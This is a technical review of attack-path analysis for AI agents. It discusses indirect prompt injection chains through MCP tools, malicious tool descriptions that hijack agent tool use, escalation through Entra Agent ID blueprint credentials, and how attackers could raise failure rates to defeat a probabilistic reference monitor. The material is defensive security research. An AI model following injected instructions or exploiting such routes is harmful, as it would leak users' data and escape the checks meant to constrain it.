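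An attacker who controls one agent identity can't add a password to it, but an attacker who can add a credential to the blueprint can act as every agent identity created from it. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) gives the limit as 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant (an organisation's own Entra directory). An ordinary application has only one account per tenant. A software supplier's blueprint can also serve many customers, and a credential added to it in the supplier's tenant then works for the agents in every customer's tenant.

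Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports about 460 tests of what various roles, owners and permissions could do to Agent ID objects, of which 60 succeeded. A blueprint's owner could make every tested change to it, and so could anyone with the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role. The Application Administrator role gave no control over blueprints, so a defender can't assume that the older rules for applications apply to them.

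Microsoft does not let agents hold the most powerful role, Global Administrator, but Compass Security showed how a blueprint's owner could obtain that role by acting as an agent with permission to assign roles. Entra blocked only 97 of the 1,041 permissions that Compass Security tried to give an agent identity.

Neither team tested SpecterOps' extension, but their experiments support its premise that control of a blueprint extends to the agents under it. I trust this part of the graph most because it doesn't depend on what a language model does. The attacker can use the agent's account without running the agent.

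### When in doubt, leave it out

Shamir omits any relationship that the software cannot yet collect and validate reliably. The software adds an `AZAgent_ActsAs` edge only after confirming that the agent uses something other than the current user's credentials.

BloodHound is less strict with Active Directory. Robbins explains that it draws edges for remote access even though its collector can't read firewall rules, and that it ignores entries that deny a permission. Some of the resulting edges are false, which the developers accepted because they had examined hundreds of networks and found that such obstacles were rare. SpecterOps now offers a setting that removes one kind of false remote-desktop finding. Nobody could have had comparable experience with Microsoft's agent platforms by July 2026, so the stricter rule makes sense there.

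A graph of only identities and permissions should contain few false edges, and a defender who doubts an edge can check the setting behind it. Unlike ATAG's graphs, it also stays valid when the agent's model changes, because the permissions around the agent don't depend on the model.

Correct edges can still form a false path. `AZAgent_ActsAs` leads to the maker's account, and BloodHound's other edges lead from there to everything the maker can control. But an agent whose only tool searches a document library can't delete the maker's virtual machines, even with the maker's login. Shamir doesn't explain whether the extension limits a path to what the agent's tools can do. If it doesn't, some of these paths will greatly overstate the danger.

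### The price of omission

A missing edge can mean that no relationship exists or that the software couldn't confirm one. The two cases look the same on the graph, so a defender who finds no path from a flow to a database can't rule one out. ATAG has the same problem with models missing from its database.

Inherited permissions are another likely source of missed paths. An agent identity can inherit permissions through its blueprint, and Compass Security found that these don't appear when someone inspects the identity itself. Semperis, another identity-security company, warns that audit tools that don't account for this inheritance may miss part of an agent's access. Shamir's list of modelled relationships doesn't include it.

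Collectors are also limited by what Microsoft makes available. Microsoft's inventory of Copilot Studio agents, a preview feature, excludes bots built with the first version of the product, so a collector that relied on it would miss them.

Even a complete graph goes out of date. Ngo points out that defences chosen from one snapshot of Active Directory become less effective as people log on and off and administrators change permissions. Makers can likewise change an agent's connections at any time. BloodHound Enterprise can repeat its collection on a schedule, but it would still miss a path that opens and closes between two collections.

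### Injected text has no edge

For indirect prompt injection, the more serious gap is at the start of the path. The extension records who may invoke, edit or administer an agent, but the sender of a malicious email may have none of these permissions. The published list has no edge linking an agent to the people who can write content it reads, so it omits the attacker's usual entry point.

Another reason the GitHub exploit would be hard to see in an identity graph is that the agent worked on the user's own account. No identity changed, and the graph would correctly show that the user could reach their own files. To find the dangerous combination of reading and writing, a defender needs a graph of how data flows between tools.

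A defender can still use the identity graph by assuming that an injection has succeeded and tracing which accounts and resources the attacker might reach from the agent. This fits Dehghantanha's advice to operators. The assumption is realistic for these products. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a simple prompt injection made a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card data.

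But the graph can't say how likely that first step is, a limit it shares with ATAG's yes-or-no facts.

### A product in preview, and some alternatives

SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise, so its account of the extension is also marketing. SpecterOps (2026) says customers can close attack paths before anyone exploits them. Neither that announcement nor Shamir's article reports how many paths the extension found in a real organisation, how many were false, or how many it missed. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) says the extension was still in preview and invites readers to request access.

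The free Community Edition of BloodHound has collectors for Active Directory, Entra, Azure, GitHub, Jamf and Okta, but its setup guide lists none for agents. Third parties can write their own using a format for custom nodes and edges that works in both editions, according to SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Overview*.

Netwrix's *AIHound* is an open-source tool that uses this format. It searches a computer for credentials left by any of 29 AI tools, such as access tokens in plain text files, and checks who can read those files. It exports chains that run from an AI tool to an MCP server, then to the credential the server needs and the service that credential opens. AIHound therefore covers the MCP servers missing from SpecterOps' list, but on individual computers rather than across an organisation's Microsoft accounts. Netwrix is also a security vendor, and it reports no evaluation on the project's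 page.

Veza sells a closer counterpart, a graph that shows who can invoke or manage each Copilot Studio bot and what data, flows and public MCP servers the bot can reach. Running both Veza and BloodHound on the same organisation would give some idea of how many real paths BloodHound omits because of SpecterOps' caution.

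## The case for assuming that any combination of tools can occur

A third group of researchers looks directly for dangerous sequences of tool calls, like the one in the GitHub exploit. They assume that any combination of tools can occur, because nobody can predict which tools a model will call or in what order, and they flag every combination that could cause harm. A flagged combination is a structural candidate, whether or not a model ever uses the tools that way.

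*AgentFlow* illustrates the reasoning with a small program in which one agent can search the web and hand work over to a second agent, which can send email. A model decides while the program runs whether the first agent searches, whether it hands work over, and whether the second agent sends an email, so these choices can't be determined from the code. *AgentFlow* therefore includes every step that the program allows. Program analysts call this over-approximation, and they accept that some of the resulting paths will never occur.

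### Toxic flows and the lethal trifecta

The simplest version of this analysis needs only a checklist. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Together, they are enough for an injected instruction to cause a data leak.

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks MCP makes this mistake easy because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Some tools also supply more than one of the three ingredients. A mail reader gives an agent both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three by itself.

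Six weeks later, Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, announced toxic flow analysis. Invariant argues that an analyst has to consider every possible set of tools, because an agent may combine them in ways that nobody planned, whereas ordinary software follows paths that its programmers wrote. The analysis builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how far to trust the content it handles, how sensitive its data is, and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would violate security, which Invariant calls toxic flows, and scores them.

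In the GitHub case, the tool that reads public issues is a source of untrusted text, and the tool that reads private repositories is a source of sensitive data. The tool that opens a public pull request is a sink, meaning a place where data can leave. A path through all three is called a toxic flow.

Invariant released a preview in MCP-scan, its program for checking the MCP servers installed on a computer. The announcement is enough to judge the idea but not the tool, because it doesn't explain how the software assigns labels or calculates scores and gives no figures for false alarms or missed flows.

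The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that reads a malicious page and then deletes the user's files does harm without needing any way to send data out, so a defender who checks only for the trifecta would miss that path.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal reason for examining tools together. Spera represents a system as a capability hypergraph, in which a directed edge can start at several nodes and applies only when all of them are present. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), contains everything that *A* makes available, directly or through further steps. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

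The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one edge, which makes *f* available to anyone who has both *u*₁ and *u*₂. Suppose *f* is forbidden. Then:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe;
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is also safe;
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is not.

Two agents or tools can each be safe alone but unsafe together. The lethal trifecta is the same problem with three conditions instead of two. If every edge in a graph starts at a single node, any node that two sets can reach together is already reachable from one of them alone, so the graph can't represent this problem. BloodHound therefore has to check joint conditions before it draws an edge.

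Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades. MulVAL's graphs already had AND nodes in 2006. In a follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera proves that capability hypergraphs are exactly equivalent to Datalog without variables, so the logic is the same as in the rule-based approach. Spera's contribution is a clear warning that approving components one at a time, a common practice, can't guarantee that the assembled system is safe.

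Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained at least one step that needs several conditions at once. The sequences came from ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint conditions are common, but not that dangerous ones are.

The main theorem is easy to verify, but two others in the paper appear to be wrong. One states that the gain from adding a capability never increases as the starting set grows. The three-capability example contradicts this, because adding *u*₁ to an empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {*u*₂} gains two. The other concerns minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one member is removed. Spera classes the problem of recognising such a set as coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case. But a program can test the set, then test it again without each member in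 turn, and Spera's own algorithm does each test quickly. Neither error affects the result about safe parts.

### MCP-SEC and 12,230 tools

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how many public MCP tools could contribute to a data leak. Their system, MCP-SEC, uses three labels that closely match the trifecta: tools that fetch outside text, tools that read private data, and tools that send data out. They gathered 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public listings, taking only servers packaged to run directly.

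In the first stage, a language model labeled each server's tools based on their descriptions and input fields, and three reviewers checked the labels. This stage flagged 5,666 tools. In the second stage, the researchers had the agent built into Cursor, a coding application, use the flagged tools, and they checked the logs to see whether each tool behaved as labeled. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and marked text so that a successful read or transfer would be obvious.

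The second stage confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total. Of these, 487 could fetch outside text, 406 could read private data, and 190 could send data out. A few could do more than one of these.

The other 4,604 flagged tools were unconfirmed, but many may work as their descriptions suggest. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to get, and others required elaborate setups or didn't run reliably. The 8.7% figure is therefore probably an underestimate.

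370 servers (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, but only two had all three capabilities. Someone who reviewed servers one at a time would therefore rarely find the full trifecta, but a user who installed three of them might end up with all three capabilities. This is the best evidence for analyzing combinations, since it comes from servers that people can install.

Zhao and colleagues probably undercounted the servers with several capabilities, though. They counted only three of 54 communication and email servers as able to bring in outside text, but anyone can send an email, and a mail-reading tool was the entry point in two of their own test chains. Assuming that any combination can occur doesn't help if a tool is mislabeled, because the search won't consider it for the role it could play.

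The researchers then built ten chains from popular tools. Nine of them randomly combined tools from different servers, and the tenth used three mail tools from one server. The researchers let Cursor act without asking for approval and ran each chain ten times. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs leaked data.

The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading work plans, and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the tools had too little in common for the model to use them together naturally. An analysis that assumes any combination can occur would still flag this chain.

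### A malicious tool among the others

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026) also gives the assumption some support, although it studies a different attack, in which one of the agent's tools is itself malicious. A model chooses tools largely by their descriptions, so a malicious tool can describe itself as a helpful companion to a popular one. The agent may then run the malicious tool just before or after the popular one, which lets it corrupt other tools' results or collect the data they handle.

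The team's scanner, Chord, generates malicious tools for each target, gives a test agent suitable tasks, and checks whether the attack succeeds. The researchers ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular agent frameworks. Chord inserted a malicious tool into the agent's work for at least 75% of them. Among those, it could collect data for 72% and corrupt results for 68%, or roughly half of all 66 tools each.

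Unlike the flagged combinations in a flow graph, these were attacks that worked. They show that a misleading description written by an attacker can change the order in which an agent uses its tools. Li and colleagues started with the attacker's tool already among the agent's tools, so their results don't show how often text in a web page or email would have the same effect.

### Flows inferred from code

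A label describes what a tool can do, but the tool's code can show whether outside text actually passes through it. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) includes a set of MCP tool attacks whose parts are harmless alone, such as an attack in which one server drops data and another sends it out. It reduces them all to one data-flow question, which is whether a request or a returned value carries something to a sink that isn't cleared to receive it.

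In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) built MCP-BiFlow to answer questions like this for MCP servers. It traces the values an agent sends to a tool to see whether they can reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It also traces outside content and sensitive internal data back through the tool to the result that the model reads, which is how an indirect prompt injection gets into the model's context.

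MCP-BiFlow first finds the code that runs when an agent calls each tool. This is difficult because servers register tools in many different ways. MCP-BiFlow then marks the sources and sinks and follows values through the functions between them. For a tool that fetches web pages, the page's text is a source and the result the tool returns is a sink. Most of the process follows fixed rules, and a language model decides only unclear cases, such as whether a check in the code blocks a flow.

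MCP-BiFlow found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a test. The researchers then ran it on 15,452 server repositories, where it produced 549 groups of candidate paths. Their manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers.

That is fewer than 1% of the repositories, whereas MCP-SEC found a risky tool in 27% of servers. Much of the gap probably comes from what the two teams counted. Hou and colleagues counted unsafe paths that they confirmed in the code, while MCP-SEC also counted tools that do exactly what their developers intended. For example, a mail sender with no unsafe path in its code would be left out of Hou and colleagues' count, but it can still complete a chain.

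*AgentFlow* applies flow analysis to whole agent programs. It reported risky paths from a prompt to a tool in 238 of 5,399 projects, or 4.4%. Two of its authors checked 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the data could reach the tool, but the tool could do less harm than *AgentFlow* assumed. Some of these tools could only read from a database.

The pair also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found that *AgentFlow* had missed a real risk in nine of them. The causes included tools attached while the program was running and custom code that *AgentFlow* didn't recognise. So an analysis that includes every step the model might take can still miss risks if the software doesn't detect all the tools.

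### Flows inferred from descriptions alone

Code isn't always available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, found that 16% of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry offered a remote service without publishing either a package or a link to the source code. They tried to find out how much an analyst could infer from the tool descriptions that every server has to provide. (They named their software MCPSEC, but it has no connection to MCP-SEC.)

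A language model reads the descriptions and guesses how each tool might work inside, keeping even doubtful guesses. A conventional program assembles the guesses into possible flows and discards any that make no sense. The language model then rates each flow on four points:

- whether the outside text would arrive intact;
- how easily an attacker could write to its source;
- whether the tool's output could express an instruction;
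- whether anything would filter the text on the way.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 177 tools from 20 widely used servers, and it flagged 143 of them. To see whether the inferred flows existed, they ran each flagged tool with harmless inputs and recorded what came back:

| What the tool returned | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text, word for word | 16 | 11.2% |
| Outside text, reformatted or trimmed | 88 | 61.5% |
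| Only metadata | 20 | 14.0% |
| No outside content | 19 | 13.3% |

Most of the inferred flows were therefore real, but more than a quarter of the flagged tools returned nothing likely to carry an injected instruction. Those that returned no outside content often only wrote data or operated a web page, such as a tool that clicks a button and reports the click. The researchers read the source code and found that only six of the 143 tools had an effective filter against injections. More often, a tool was harmless because it happened to reduce the outside text to an identifier, a count or a status code.

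Zhang and colleagues also carried out controlled attacks, which confirmed that 95 of the 177 tools were vulnerable. Their method had flagged 94 of these, but it had flagged 81% of all the tools, and flagging every tool would have caught all 95.

A comparison with a simpler method is more informative. The researchers gave the same language model the descriptions and a chance to revise its answers, but left out the step-by-step reconstruction of flows. This simpler method flagged 98 tools and caught 81 of the 95 confirmed vulnerabilities. The fuller method flagged 45 more tools and caught 13 more of the vulnerabilities. Most of the simpler method's misses were on collaboration platforms, where it classified operations such as retrieving a user's profile as trusted. The fuller method identified that a stranger could write the profile's biography.

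Whether finding 13 more vulnerabilities is worth 45 more alarms depends on how much work it takes to check each alarm. Some of the other alarms may also be correct, because the researchers couldn't safely test every tool. They counted a tool as vulnerable if attacker-controlled text could reach the model through it in a form that could work as an instruction, even if no model would obey it. They examined each tool separately, so their figures describe possible entry points, not complete attack paths.

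### What a defender can do with the list

The main reason to accept false alarms is that a defender can investigate an alarm and dismiss it, but won't investigate a path that the analysis left out. Attackers look for whatever security software misses. Willison makes a similar point about filters that claim to stop 95% of attacks, saying that 95% is a failing grade in web security.

A defender may not need to examine the whole list, because removing every tool that can send data out prevents all leaks of this kind. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed published attacks by blocking the route by which data leaves, and he advises people who mix their own tools to avoid combining all three capabilities. In Zhao and colleagues' count, tools that send data were the rarest of the three kinds, so there may be relatively few to remove.

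But many agents need all three ingredients to be useful. An assistant that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and sends a reply has all three by design. Its owner already knows that it can read and send, and a warning that these abilities are dangerous together doesn't help the owner much in deciding which protection to add first.

The lists can also be very long. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, scanned 67 repositories of agent software for individual operations that could do harm, such as running a command or writing a file, and found 23,866, an average of 356 per repository. There would be even more combinations of these operations.

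Cui argues that a risky operation alone is weak evidence of danger. One tool might run a command that comes straight from the agent, another might replace the agent's input with a fixed command, and a third might accept only commands on an approved list. A simple scan would flag all three because they contain the same operation. Cui's software therefore also looks for a link between the agent's input and the operation, which it found in 41% of cases, and for possible protections, which it found in 13%.

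Cui then reproduced 22 of the flagged behaviours in controlled tests. Only one was a confirmed vulnerability, and one more was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that kept them from qualifying. The 22 weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the 23,866 operations are vulnerable. But they show that a list that leaves out protections can easily mislead a defender about where the danger is.

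A list based only on tools also leaves out the model. Zhao and colleagues tried one of their chains in five applications, with three styles of injected instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The tools were the same each time, so an analysis of the tools alone would have produced the same warning for all three models.

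## The case for putting probabilities on the steps

If each step in an attack graph had a probability, the same chain of tools could rank higher for a model that often follows injected instructions than for one that rarely does. Gemini 2.5 Flash often followed them in Zhao and colleagues' test.

Phillips and Swiler put probabilities on the edges of their network graphs in 1998. Later researchers struggled to find good numbers and to combine them without double counting.

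### Combining scores with AND and OR

*An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (Wang, Islam and colleagues, 2008) gives the basic formulas. Its graph contains exploits, which are attacker steps, and conditions, which hold before or after a step. Each exploit *e* has an individual score *p*(*e*), the probability that an attacker carries it out once all its conditions hold. The cumulative score *P* also accounts for how likely the attacker is to reach that point.

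- **AND:** if an exploit *e* needs two conditions, *P*(*e*) = *p*(*e*) × *P*(*c*₁) × *P*(*c*₂).
- **OR:** if either of two exploits produces a condition *c*, *P*(*c*) = *P*(*e*₁) + *P*(*e*₂) − *P*(*e*₁) × *P*(*e*₂).

The subtraction in the second formula keeps attackers who succeed both ways from being counted twice.

In one example, an attacker can get a user account on a file server in two ways. One is a remote login, which works only if the server trusts the attacker's machine. That condition has a score of 0.8 and the login has a score of 0.9, which multiply to 0.72. The other is exploiting a software bug, which takes more skill and has a score of 0.1. The score for getting the account is therefore 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748.

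Wang, Islam and colleagues interpret an individual score as the fraction of attackers who can and will carry out the step. This doesn't fit indirect prompt injection well, because the attacker's work ends when the text is in place, and whether the next step happens depends on the model.

The formulas also assume that the steps are independent. The team acknowledges this and leaves the problem for future work.

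### Bayesian attack graphs

*Network vulnerability assessment using Bayesian networks* (Liu and Man, 2005) introduced the term "Bayesian attack graph". In a Bayesian network, each node is an uncertain quantity with a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes leading into it. Liu and Man chose Bayesian networks partly because they take less space than a list of every attack path. They used a standard algorithm to find the best subset of paths, given what a defender knows about attackers.

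*Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) gives the fullest definition of a Bayesian attack graph, as a tuple (*S*, *τ*, *ε*, *P*). *S* contains true-or-false attributes, such as "the attacker has user access to this machine". *τ* contains the edges, *ε* marks each node that has parents as AND or OR, and *P* contains the probability tables.

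For an AND node, the probability is zero if any parent is false. If all are true, it is the product of the probabilities of the exploits involved. For an OR node, the probability is zero if every parent is false, and otherwise it is

1 − ∏ (1 − Pr(*e*ᵢ)),

where the product covers the exploits whose starting conditions are true. If every exploit is certain to work, both formulas give 1 whenever the conditions hold, so the deterministic attack graph is a special case.

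A Bayesian network also lets an analyst work backward from evidence. In the file-server example, if the administrator learns that an attacker has the account, the probability that the remote login succeeded rises from 0.72 to 0.72 ÷ 0.748, or about 0.96. Poolsappasit and colleagues use updates like this to revise a defence plan while the computer network is running. They also use a search algorithm to choose protective measures within a budget. Their test network had eight machines and produced 20 attack scenarios.

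They criticise Liu and Man for not explaining where the probability of each attack comes from. They take their own probabilities partly from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate software bugs, and partly from the administrator's beliefs about which threats are likely. There is no comparably established source of probabilities for attacks on agents.

### When paths share a step

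The OR formula gives the wrong answer when two paths depend on the same earlier step. *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) shows how large the error can be, using an example where an attacker must complete one step and can then choose any of five exploits to reach the goal. Every step has a probability of 0.5.

Suppose the first step and each of the five exploits that follow it succeed independently with probability 0.5. The probability that at least one exploit works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. The first step also has to work, so the attacker's overall probability of success is about 0.48. Treating the five paths as independent gives each a probability of 0.25 and an overall probability of 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76. This is too high because it counts the shared first step as five separate attempts.

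Homer and colleagues fix this by combining the paths separately for each possible outcome of the shared step, then weighting each result by the probability of that outcome. In the example, this gives 0.5 × 0.97 for success and 0.5 × 0 for failure. Their algorithm finds the shared steps in MulVAL's graphs automatically. It also handles cycles, which are common in attack graphs but not allowed in ordinary Bayesian networks.

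Shared steps make the attack look too likely here, but they make a branching attack look too unlikely in ATAG, which multiplies scores.

Homer and colleagues convert each exploit's CVSS difficulty rating into a probability: 0.9 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.2 for high. CVSS doesn't cover tricking an employee into opening a malicious page, so they suggest getting that probability from the administrator's answer to a multiple-choice question. Of the steps in a network attack, this one most resembles a prompt injection.

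Their correction works for dependencies that appear in the graph. They also add nodes for hidden dependencies, but someone has to know these exist. Agents probably have many hidden dependencies, because several agents often run on the same model and a text that misleads one may well mislead the rest.

### Correlations that are only partly known

An analyst can avoid assuming independence by calculating a range of probabilities that covers every correlation consistent with what is known. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) describes Praline, a version of Datalog that does this. The user supplies the probability of each fact and any known correlations, and Praline returns lower and upper limits on the probability of each conclusion.

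Their medical example estimates the risk of heart disease for a patient with chest pain who hasn't had the other tests. Abnormal results on those tests tend to occur together. Assuming the results are independent gives a risk of 0.07%, while the true figure in this simplified model is between 1.5% and 2.1%, more than twenty times as high.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (June 2026) applies the same idea to agents. It is by Alaia Solko-Breslin and four colleagues from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities. One of them, Somesh Jha, also worked on *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*.

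Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a reference monitor that intercepts each proposed tool call and works out what the call would do. It then calculates an upper bound on the probability that the agent's actions, including this one, violate a policy. If the bound exceeds a set limit, the monitor blocks the call and tells the agent why.

Most such monitors require yes-or-no facts, but those facts often come from imperfect software. For example, a detector might report a 45% chance that a file contains personal data.

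### Two messages, three answers

The paper's first example concerns a policy against sending a company's confidential information to an outside service. The agent wants to make a call that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives the first a 0.45 probability of containing such information, and the second 0.25. The limit is 0.50. The result depends on how the monitor combines the two risks:

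| Method | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each message | 0.45 and 0.25 are both below 0.50 | Allow |
| Assume independence | 1 − (0.55 × 0.75) = 0.5875 | Block |
| Worst case over all correlations | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 | Block |

The first method discards the probabilities too early. Two moderate risks become two "no" answers, so the monitor reports no risk.

The other two methods both block the call here, but they would disagree if the limit were 0.60. The true joint risk could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70. It is 0.70 if the two messages are never confidential at the same time, because their risks then add up, and 0.45 if the second message is confidential only when the first is.

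For these messages, 0.70 is probably too high. The first gives revenue figures for a project and the second asks for a press release about them, so if one is confidential, the other probably is too. With a positive correlation, the risk would be 0.5875 or less. The method lets the user declare two facts positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent.

### From a trajectory to a graph

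Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the bound for a longer task by turning the agent's actions into a Datalog derivation graph, much like MulVAL's logical attack graphs. Each tool call adds rules for how sensitive data spreads.

In their main example, an employee asks an agent to remove sensitive information from `a.txt`, combine the result with `b.txt`, copy it to a new file and email that file to an outside supplier. The monitor starts with three uncertain facts: `a.txt` is sensitive (0.9), `b.txt` is sensitive (0.2), and the redaction tool fails (0.1). The agent's actions then add three rules:

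1. The redacted file is sensitive if `a.txt` is sensitive and redaction fails.
2. The combined file is sensitive if the redacted file or `b.txt` is sensitive.
3. The copy is sensitive if the combined file is.

Assuming independence, the redacted file has a risk of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The copy then has a risk of 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272.

The worst-case leak risk is 0.3. The redaction tool might fail only on files that are sensitive, which would raise the first risk to 0.1. If `b.txt` is sensitive only when redaction works, the two risks add up to 0.3. A company that blocks emails with a leak risk of 30% or more would block this email if it used the worst-case method, but let it through if it assumed independence.

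The difference can be much larger. Suppose an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file. If the runs were independent, the probability that both fail would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the real probability could still be 0.1.

### The exact linear program

The worst case in that example was easy to find by hand. For the general case, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to constraints that are also sums.

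The program considers every possible combination of true and false facts, called a world, and gives each world a probability. It chooses these probabilities to make the total for the unsafe worlds as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

- a world that breaks one of the rules has probability zero;
- each starting fact has a total probability within its known range;
- the probabilities are never negative and add up to 1.

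Nothing in the program requires independence. In the file example, this is one set of probabilities that reaches the maximum:

| `a.txt` sensitive? | Redaction fails? | `b.txt` sensitive? | Probability | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 | No |
| No | No | No | 0.1 | No |

The three facts have their required totals of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the two worlds with a leak add up to 0.3.

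This method is exact, but the number of worlds doubles with each added fact. Six facts give 64 worlds, and thirty give more than a billion, far too many for a monitor that has to return a result before each tool call.

### The faster semidefinite relaxation

The faster version keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. It stores them in a square matrix, *M*, which has 496 distinct entries for thirty facts.

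Pairs are enough to express the rules because any rule with more than two conditions can be split into rules with two conditions. If a fact requires both *u* and *w*, its probability is the joint entry *M*ᵤ,w. If either is enough, its probability is *M*ᵤ + *M*w − *M*ᵤ,w.

The program then looks for the positive semidefinite table that gives the highest risk. Every table from a real probability distribution is positive semidefinite, but so are some tables that don't correspond to any real distribution, which is why this is called a relaxation. Because the search covers all the real possibilities and some impossible ones, its answer can be too high but never too low, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove. The faster method can therefore block a safe call, but it won't allow one that the exact method would block.

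The printed constraints seem to omit the requirement that the probability of two facts both being true can't be negative. Without it, the relaxation gives about 0.80 for the two messages, when the true worst case is 0.70. The bound is still safe, but looser than necessary. The team's software may well include the missing constraint, since its benchmark results are close to exact.

### Failure rates, and attackers who change them

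The bound is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. To estimate how often a tool fails, a security engineer tests it on *N* examples with known answers and counts the failures, *k*. The observed rate *k*/*N* could be too low by luck, so the engineer uses a Clopper–Pearson upper bound:

*u* = *F*⁻¹(1 − *α*; *k* + 1, *N* − *k*)

Here *F*⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution. If the true failure rate were *u*, the engineer would see *k* or fewer failures with probability *α*. With *α* = 0.05 and no failures in 100 tests, the bound is about 3%. With five failures in 100, it is about 10%, twice the observed rate.

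This accounts for bad luck in testing but not for an attacker, because the paper assumes that attackers do not affect the failure rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues say this assumption could be justified if the tools process only trusted inputs or are robust against manipulation, but they don't test either condition.

This is a serious limitation for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker writes some of the text that the agent and its tools process. A detector might miss 3% of ordinary confidential files but far more when an injected instruction has led the agent to rewrite them first. The paper's threat model lets the attacker know the failure rates. If the attacker can also raise them, the calculated limit is no longer guaranteed.

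### How well the bound performed

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent trajectories from the ATBench benchmark. They compared it with Praline, with a Monte Carlo simulation that assumes independence, and with a deterministic monitor that has a separate threshold for each fact.

They measured "security" as the share of unsafe actions that a method blocked, and "utility" as the share of its blocks that were correct. With a risk limit of 0.5, the results were:

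| Method | Intercode utility | Intercode security | ATBench utility | ATBench security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Monte Carlo | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Deterministic | 1.000 | 0.702 | 1.000 | 0.950 |

The relaxation was also faster than Praline on the agent benchmarks. It averaged 221 milliseconds to Praline's 1,015 on Intercode, and 303 to Praline's 7,227 on ATBench. Praline was faster on six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, at 330 milliseconds to the relaxation's 1,927. Praline also had slightly better utility on ATBench when the limit was 0.8.

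These scores show that the relaxation closely matches the exact linear program's answer on small graphs. They don't measure how many real leaks the monitor would stop, because an action counted as unsafe if the exact program put its worst-case risk above the limit, whether or not anything would have leaked. Any method that never underestimates the worst case gets a perfect security score by definition, so only the utility and speed figures test the relaxation. The evaluation also used randomly generated probabilities for the detectors and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact program couldn't handle them.

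Much of the gap between Monte Carlo and the other method in the main test came from the choice of inputs, not from the independence assumption. The simulation drew each probability from anywhere in its range, which lowers the estimated risk regardless of any correlation. Using the top of each range instead raised its security on Intercode from 0.702 to 0.830 at a limit of 0.5, and from 0.600 to 0.958 at a limit of 0.2.

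Assuming independence can also make the monitor block too often. When the researchers specified positive correlations among all the input files and set the limit at 0.2, only 61% of the simulation's blocks were correct, compared with 98% of the relaxation's. Knowing something about the correlations can therefore make the monitor much more useful.

### A check on one run, not a map of paths

The method needs a trajectory to analyse. It doesn't list attack paths before deployment, so a defender can't use it to decide which of an agent's tools to restrict first. It also doesn't estimate how likely a model is to follow an injected instruction, because the monitor does its calculation after the model has proposed the call. This avoids the hardest prediction in an injection-to-action chain, but a defender would need that estimate to produce a ranking.

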